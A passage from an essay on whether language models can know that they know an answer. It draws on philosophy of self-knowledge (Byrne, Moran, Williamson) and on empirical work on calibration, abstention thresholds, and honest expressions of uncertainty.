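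Byrne's rule also does little to detect mistakes. Someone who believes p without knowing it, and who tries to follow the rule, will wrongly conclude that they know p. Suppose a model firmly believes every answer it gives, including *The Phantom of the Opera* for the 1993 premiere. If it applies the rule each time, it will claim to know every answer. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate will both be 100%, so its claims won't separate correct answers from wrong ones. On the transparency account, it could still know that it knows whenever it does know. A model that uses cues could do much better on every measure of discrimination because it could learn, for example, that it is often wrong about dates. High scores for self-prediction are therefore poor evidence of transparent self-knowledge, and low scores do not rule it out.

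Some knowledge may not be available to the rule. Das and Salow describe a person who can dial a friend's number without thinking but cannot otherwise bring it to mind. This person cannot reason from the number to the conclusion that they know it. A model might be in a similar position if what it has learned affects its answers but not its self-predictions. This seemed to happen when Fu and colleagues taught a model the answers to thousands of questions and it then judged fewer of those questions answerable. Robert Gordon made a related proposal, that people find out what they believe by answering the corresponding question about the world. *Reading One's Own Mind* rejects this proposal on the grounds that it cannot explain the full range of self-awareness.

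### Forecasting an answer and standing behind it

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran raises a different objection to treating self-knowledge as prediction. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can predict from his past that he will soon gamble again. The prediction may be accurate, and a friend could make it too. But when the gambler asks himself whether he will gamble, he also has to make up his mind, which he can't do just by gathering evidence about his habits.

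According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says they believe taxes on the wealthy should rise commits themselves to that view, which they would not do by merely reporting a state such as an itch. Philosophers call such a statement of belief an avowal.

A model that forecasts "85% likely that I can answer this" has not committed to an answer and could consistently go on to name any musical. Someone who says "I know that it was *Sunset Boulevard*" makes a claim about the musical as well as about themselves, so if it was a different musical, they are wrong about both. A model trained only to forecast its success has not learned to commit to an answer by making the forecast.

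However, Moran's argument is about belief and intention, and knowledge is less up to the knower. A person can settle whether they believe that *Sunset Boulevard* was the musical by considering the evidence and making up their mind, but whether they know it also depends on whether it is true and how they learned it. Someone unsure whether they remember a title or guessed it may have good reason to consult their own record. An avowal might therefore give someone special authority about whether they believe an answer, but to check whether they know it, they may still have to treat themselves partly as an outsider would.

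If Moran's gambler has relapsed after every earlier resolution, he may know that he will relapse again. The objection is that this knowledge cannot replace a decision. That leaves open whether a model could know that it knows an answer by forecasting its own correctness.

### Reliable over which questions?

A more serious problem for the reliability case is that the 97% depends on which questions one counts. Suppose a model concludes "I know this" whenever a question contains a famous name. In a set of 1,000 such questions, 950 are about a well-known fact and 50 are about an obscure one. The model's conclusion is true for 945 of the well-known facts and 25 of the obscure ones, so it is right for 97% of all the questions but only 50% of those about obscure facts.

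The Lloyd Webber question could fall into either group. Many people know that he wrote *Sunset Boulevard*, but few could connect it with a particular day in December. The process is reliable if we describe it as "judging questions about famous people", but not if we describe it as "judging questions about obscure facts by the fame of the person". The model does the same thing under both descriptions. This is the generality problem again, now for the belief that one knows the answer instead of the answer itself.

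The same problem affects the 2022 value head trained on trivia, which was well calibrated on trivia but not on other tasks. No single figure therefore describes how reliable its self-predictions are.

A reliabilist can reply that human abilities have limits too. People know what they see in daylight, even though they often misjudge shapes at night. But people can usually tell that it is dark and become more careful. A model that kept reporting high confidence on unfamiliar questions, where its cues no longer work, would be more like someone who could not tell day from night. Its predictions on familiar questions could still be knowledge, but only if it would not easily have encountered unfamiliar ones in the same setting.

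That condition is hard to meet for cues based on fame. The quiz question about the premiere could easily have been about who gave Lloyd Webber his first piano lesson, and the model would have predicted that it knew that answer too. Its correct prediction about the premiere therefore seems partly lucky. A prediction based only on the model's high overall success rate would also face the lottery problem. The objection would mostly disappear if the model's prediction would have been low had it not learned the title, even if the model made that prediction by inference. The proposed experiment with invented people would test this.

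### Why even a direct signal leaves borderline cases

Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowing something does not always put one in a position to know that one knows it, as long as one's powers of discrimination are limited. If he is right, this would hold for a model with such limits even if it could sense directly whether it knows an answer.

His example is a person looking at a distant tree and judging its height by eye. Suppose it is 20 metres tall and the person cannot distinguish heights a metre apart. Let h_n mean that the tree is n metres tall. The argument uses the following assumptions:

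1. The person knows the limits of their eyesight. For every n, they know that if the tree is n + 1 metres tall, they do not know that it isn't n metres tall: K(h_(n+1) → ¬K¬h_n).
2. They know that the tree is not 0 metres tall: K¬h_0.
3. They know whatever follows from things they know.
4. The KK principle holds, so whatever they know, they know that they know.

By the KK principle, the person knows that they know the tree is not 0 metres tall. They also know that if it were 1 metre tall, they would not know that it isn't 0 metres tall. It follows that the tree isn't 1 metre tall, and by the third assumption they know that too. By the same reasoning, they know it isn't 2 metres tall, and after 20 such steps, they know it isn't 20 metres tall. But it is 20 metres tall, and nobody can know something false, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Williamson rejects the KK principle.

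The general idea is that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person knows that something is true only if it is also true in the cases they can't tell apart from the actual one. This applies to inner signals as well as to eyesight.

Suppose a model counts as knowing an answer if it would give that answer in at least 90% of samples. Suppose also that it has a direct signal of this rate, but cannot distinguish rates up to 4 percentage points apart. If the actual rate is 92%, the model knows the answer. But it cannot rule out a rate of 88%, at which it would not know the answer, so it cannot know from this signal that it knows. It can know this only if the rate is at least 94%. To know that it knows that it knows, it needs another 4-point margin, so the rate must be at least 98%. One more level would require 102%, which is impossible.

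Between 90% and 94%, then, the model knows the answer but cannot tell from the signal that it does. An estimate inferred from cues would have the same kind of gap, which would be wider if the estimate were less precise than the signal. With a margin of 9 points, for example, the gap would run from 90% to 99%. Borderline failures therefore do not show that a prediction is an inference. When two models disagree about an answer, each is often unsure of it, so even a direct signal would probably do poorly on such questions.

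Das and Salow argue, against Williamson, that the transparency account can preserve a version of the KK principle together with a reliability requirement. They think the dispute depends on how one describes the method behind an inferred belief. Byrne's rule cannot give a false result if the method is reasoning from something one knows, but it can if the method is reasoning from something one believes. In that case, a person near the margin might easily have held the same belief without knowledge. According to Das and Salow, McHugh accepts that a person may know something without being able to form a safe belief that they know it, but holds that they can still count as being in a position to know that they know it.

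These defences would not extend to a model that reads a signal or a cue. They work, if at all, because the reasoning starts from the known answer. The model's reasoning would start from the signal or cue instead, and a model can have a strong signal for an answer that it does not know.

### Two readings of "knowing that one knows"

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "knowing that one knows". The phrase can mean knowing, by any good means, that one knows the answer, or knowing this in a way that only the knower can.

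Reliabilism supports the broader reading, as do the views of Ryle, Carruthers and Cassam, and experiments on human memory make it hard to defend a stricter one for everyday judgments about what one will remember. On the broader reading, a model could learn that it knows an answer from a record of its past results, just as an observer could. Privileged access would improve its predictions but would not be required. Evidence that the model's conclusion could easily have been false counts against saying that it knows that it knows. For example, it might confidently predict that it can answer questions about famous names when it never learned the relevant facts.

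The narrower reading comes from discussions of thoughts and feelings. *Introduction to Knowing Our Own Minds* (2000) contrasts knowledge of one's own mind with knowledge of other people's, which requires grounds one can state, such as what they said and did. McHugh's account of self-knowledge excludes even true judgments that a person reaches by observing their own behaviour or accepting a psychoanalyst's word. The arguments from transparency and avowal belong to this reading. They show that a forecast from topic or fame is the wrong kind of self-knowledge, but not that it isn't knowledge. But knowing that one knows probably can't be wholly of the narrower kind, because McHugh limits his account to current conscious states, and whether someone knows the date of a premiere depends on the date as well as on their mind.

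Williamson's argument gives a reason not to require a model or a person to recognise every case in which they know something, whichever route they use.

A prediction based on how strongly an answer stands out seems to fall between the two readings, since the model infers it from information that an outsider normally lacks. But an engineer who measured the strength of the model's leading answer could apply the same rule, "if the signal is strong, the model knows", and do as well as the model. The way of knowing is therefore not private, even though the information is private in practice. By contrast, an engineer who used Byrne's rule would go from knowing that the musical was *Sunset Boulevard* to concluding that the model knows it too. That conclusion may well be false, because the engineer knows many things that the model never learned.

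## What the difference changes for honesty and abstention

A company that uses a language model to answer customers' questions and wants few wrong answers has little reason to care which reading of "knowing that one knows" is correct. It needs an estimate of how likely each answer is to be right and a rule for when to withhold an answer. If two estimates are equally accurate, the rule works equally well with either, wherever they came from.

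### A rule for when to answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being correct then earns on average

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only if p is above 75%, so the model should answer above 75% and abstain below it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose writing such rules into the instructions of tests. For a threshold t, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. (They give the cost for a threshold of 75% as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

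In the earlier example of 100 quiz questions, the model gets 70 right if it answers them all, and scores 70 − 90 = −20. Predictor B gave 60 of the questions a 95% chance and the other 40 a 32.5% chance. A model that follows B answers only the 60, gets 57 right and scores 57 − 9 = 48. It scores 48 whether B detected stored answers in the model's hidden states or judged the questions by how famous the names in them were. Calibration also affects the score. Predictor C sorted the questions the same way but gave the two groups 60% and 10%, so a model that followed C would never answer and would score 0.

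Xiao and colleagues tested selective answering with an outside predictor trained on the records of eight models. With at most 5% of the given answers allowed to be wrong, Llama3-70B could answer 30.0% more questions using this predictor than using its own confidence, and 10.8% more than using a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. (It is unclear from the wording whether these are percentage points or relative gains.) The first comparison is uneven because Llama had no training in judging its own answers. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.584, against 0.849 for the eight-model predictor. The second comparison is fairer because both predictors had been trained. Neither shows how well Llama would have done if trained to judge itself, but a company choosing among the tools it has can still benefit from using the eight-model predictor.

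### When the model or the questions change

A model's estimate of its own correctness stays accurate only while the signs it relies on correlate with correct answers. Knowing what the estimate is based on therefore helps predict where it will fail.

Suppose the company updates its model, and the update adds some facts and damages others. A predictor trained on the old model's record still predicts what the old model would get right. Under the rule above, the company forgoes 1 point whenever this predictor blocks a newly learned answer and loses 3 whenever it lets through an answer the model no longer knows. Average scores could hide these errors, because only a few facts would have changed. On Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training, the general predictor of Xiao and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that model's own record. The general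 predictor would probably also do well on average after an update, because most questions would be about as hard for the new version as for the old one.

An estimate read from the model's hidden states could follow such changes, but it can go out of date too. When Fu and colleagues taught a model new batches of facts, a judgement component they had trained earlier became less accurate until they retrained it.

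Questions from outside the training topics mainly harm a predictor's calibration. After training on the academic questions of MMLU, the general predictor ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did, with AUROCs of 0.896 and 0.895. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA predictor, so a fixed threshold of 75% would have accepted the wrong set of answers. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031. The 2022 value head had the same weakness, even though it read the model's own hidden states. In both cases, the learned relation between a sign and success stopped holding, whether the sign was inside or outside the model.

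Recalibration needs marked examples, which may not exist for an unusual topic. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they answered questions in English and in Marathi, an Indian language. The quality of their confidence changed little when existing questions were translated into Marathi, but it was much worse on 201 questions that native speakers wrote about local events, using Marathi news reports. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in what the models had learned about the region rather than in the language. A model that could detect whether it had stored a local fact should have lowered its confidence when the fact was missing, so the result is a reason to doubt that these models' confidence depends on such detection.

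Familiarity can mislead a model about what it knows when a question pairs a famous name with an obscure fact, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal switched off for Andrej Karpathy. An outsider who uses fame to predict what the model knows makes the same mistake. The harm depends on who is asking. The model described earlier concludes "I know this" whenever it sees a famous name, and is right about 97% of a mixed set of questions but only 50% of those about obscure facts. If it answers correctly exactly when it knows the answer, and loses 3 points for each wrong answer, it earns 0.97 − 0.09 = 0.88 points per question on the mixed set. For a specialist who asks only about obscure facts, it earns 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 point per question, which is worse than never answering.

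An estimate based on how strongly one answer stands out could do better here. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation was a sign that no date stood out, so the estimate would have been low. But this kind of estimate fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

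A question can also seem familiar because of its wording. Someone could ask who gave Lloyd Webber his first piano lesson, but phrase it like a popular quiz question and mention several of his hits. Any estimate that relies on names or phrasing would probably rise, whether it came from the model or an outsider, although the new wording would add nothing to the model's knowledge. This seems not to have been tested directly with self-predictions. The closest evidence is that adding incorrect sentences on the right topic raised the predictions of the model that Fu and colleagues trained, and that wrong hints partly misled the 2022 predictor. An estimate based on retrieval should be less vulnerable, unless the new wording suggests an answer, as it could by mentioning the wrong piano teacher.

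### Whether confidence drives abstention

A separate program could apply the 75% rule by blocking the model's answers. But a model can also decline to answer on its own, and then it matters whether its confidence affects that decision. Kumaran and colleagues investigated this in March 2026 with a four-phase experiment.

In the first phase of one experiment, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options and no way to abstain, and researchers calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities they gave to the options. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of a question's general difficulty, its topic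 and wording, or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

That figure is close to the 75% in the rule above, but GPT-4o did not apply the rule strictly, and only 69.1% of the answers it gave were correct. With 3 points off for a wrong answer, it would have scored about −10 per 100 questions. It would have scored −45 without abstaining and 0 if it had never answered.

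Its confidence contained more information than this. On a separate set of questions, confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If it did equally well on the main set, and confidence for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the model could have reached an accuracy of about 94% and a score of about 33 by answering only the 43% of questions it was most confident about. So confidence can be the best available predictor of a model's decisions even though the model uses it poorly.

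The third phase was the steering experiment that moved Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%, compared with 28.2% without steering. The researchers attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26.2% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it seems. The measured shift includes the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma always chose its most probable option, so a large enough shift away from abstaining guarantees that it answers. The steering vector has a similar problem because it also reflects the preference for answering over abstaining. The intervention therefore shows that an internal state controls whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that this state is an estimate of how likely Gemma is to be correct.

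In the fourth phase, which set explicit thresholds from 0% to 100%, GPT-4o's confidence from the first phase affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

Gemma's hidden states at the end of the question, before the answer options, contained almost no trace of its confidence, so the confidence was not a P(IK) formed from the question alone. The hidden states just before the answer did contain it, but beyond the confidence itself they held no information about correctness that helped to predict abstention. The researchers conclude that confidence, rather than "privileged access to answer correctness", drives the decision whether to abstain.

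A probe may predict a model's errors well without affecting what the model does, so it prevents none of them until someone builds it into a filter. If a signal drives the model's decision to abstain, training that makes the signal more accurate should directly improve those decisions. But anything that inflates the signal, such as a famous name, will lead the model to give answers it should have withheld.

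### What "I don't know" tells the user

Kadavath and colleagues studied self-prediction as a step towards training honest AI systems. In their view, an honest system has to evaluate its confidence in its own knowledge accurately and faithfully, which requires recognising what it does and does not know. They therefore count self-knowledge as part of honesty, together with truthfulness, calibration, explainability and not being deceptive. A model with self-knowledge could still be dishonest if it correctly estimated its chance of being right and then misreported it.

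Self-knowledge can be taken to include both knowing what one knows and accurately predicting one's own behaviour. Arguably, honesty needs only the second, as long as the model presents its prediction as a prediction. On this view, an honest model needs only as much self-knowledge as it claims to have. Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that people with this condition usually recover is being honest, even if the doctor's only evidence is the record of other patients.

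The objection seems right, so the choice of words matters. Suppose a model wrongly names *The Phantom of the Opera* as the musical that premiered on 10 December 1993. If it added "I know this", that would be false, while "I usually get such questions right" could still be true. "I know this" also commits the model to the answer, as an avowal does, and invites the user to rely on it. A stated success rate leaves the user to judge whether this question is typical. A user who knows that the question is unusually obscure can allow for that, but on reading "I know this" would assume that the model had already done so. If the model's estimate comes from the topic or the fame of a name, "I usually get such questions right" describes its evidence correctly, whereas "I know this" claims more than that evidence supports when the question is unusual.

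"I don't know" is ambiguous in a similar way. Under the rule with a penalty of 3, a model with an 85% chance of being correct should answer. If the penalty rises to 9, the threshold becomes 90%, and the same model should abstain. Under the instructions that Kalai and colleagues propose, it would then say "I don't know", although its knowledge and its chance of being correct have not changed. "I'm not sure enough to answer" would be more accurate, because the model's decision to abstain depends on both its forecast and the penalty.

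Most tests reward guessing over abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average and abstaining scores nothing, so guessing raises a model's expected score however low its estimated chance of being right. If developers train models to do well on these tests, a model may learn to guess even when its hidden states contain a clear sign that it will be wrong. Its failure to say "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that it lacks such a sign.

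Users also learn little from an answer's tone about whether it is correct. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. Unhedged answers were right about 60% of the time, well below the 75% that the rule requires, so a user who assumes the model knows whenever it doesn't hedge will often be misled.

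The sincerity of a model's "I don't know" depends on more than its accuracy. A person who says they have no idea, and then bets heavily on one answer, was probably not sincere. By analogy, we have more reason to call a model's report sincere if the state behind it also guides what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues provide some evidence of such a connection. They showed four models their own answers and had them choose one of ten descriptions of their confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right from wrong answers less well than the option probabilities did. Yet in all four models, the ratings helped to predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities and the question's difficulty.

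If a company takes a well-calibrated 90% from a separate predictor and has the model say "I'm 90% sure", the number is reliable, but the sentence wrongly presents it as the model's own confidence. An honest version, such as "A separate check gives this answer a 90% chance of being correct", would be just as useful to the customer.
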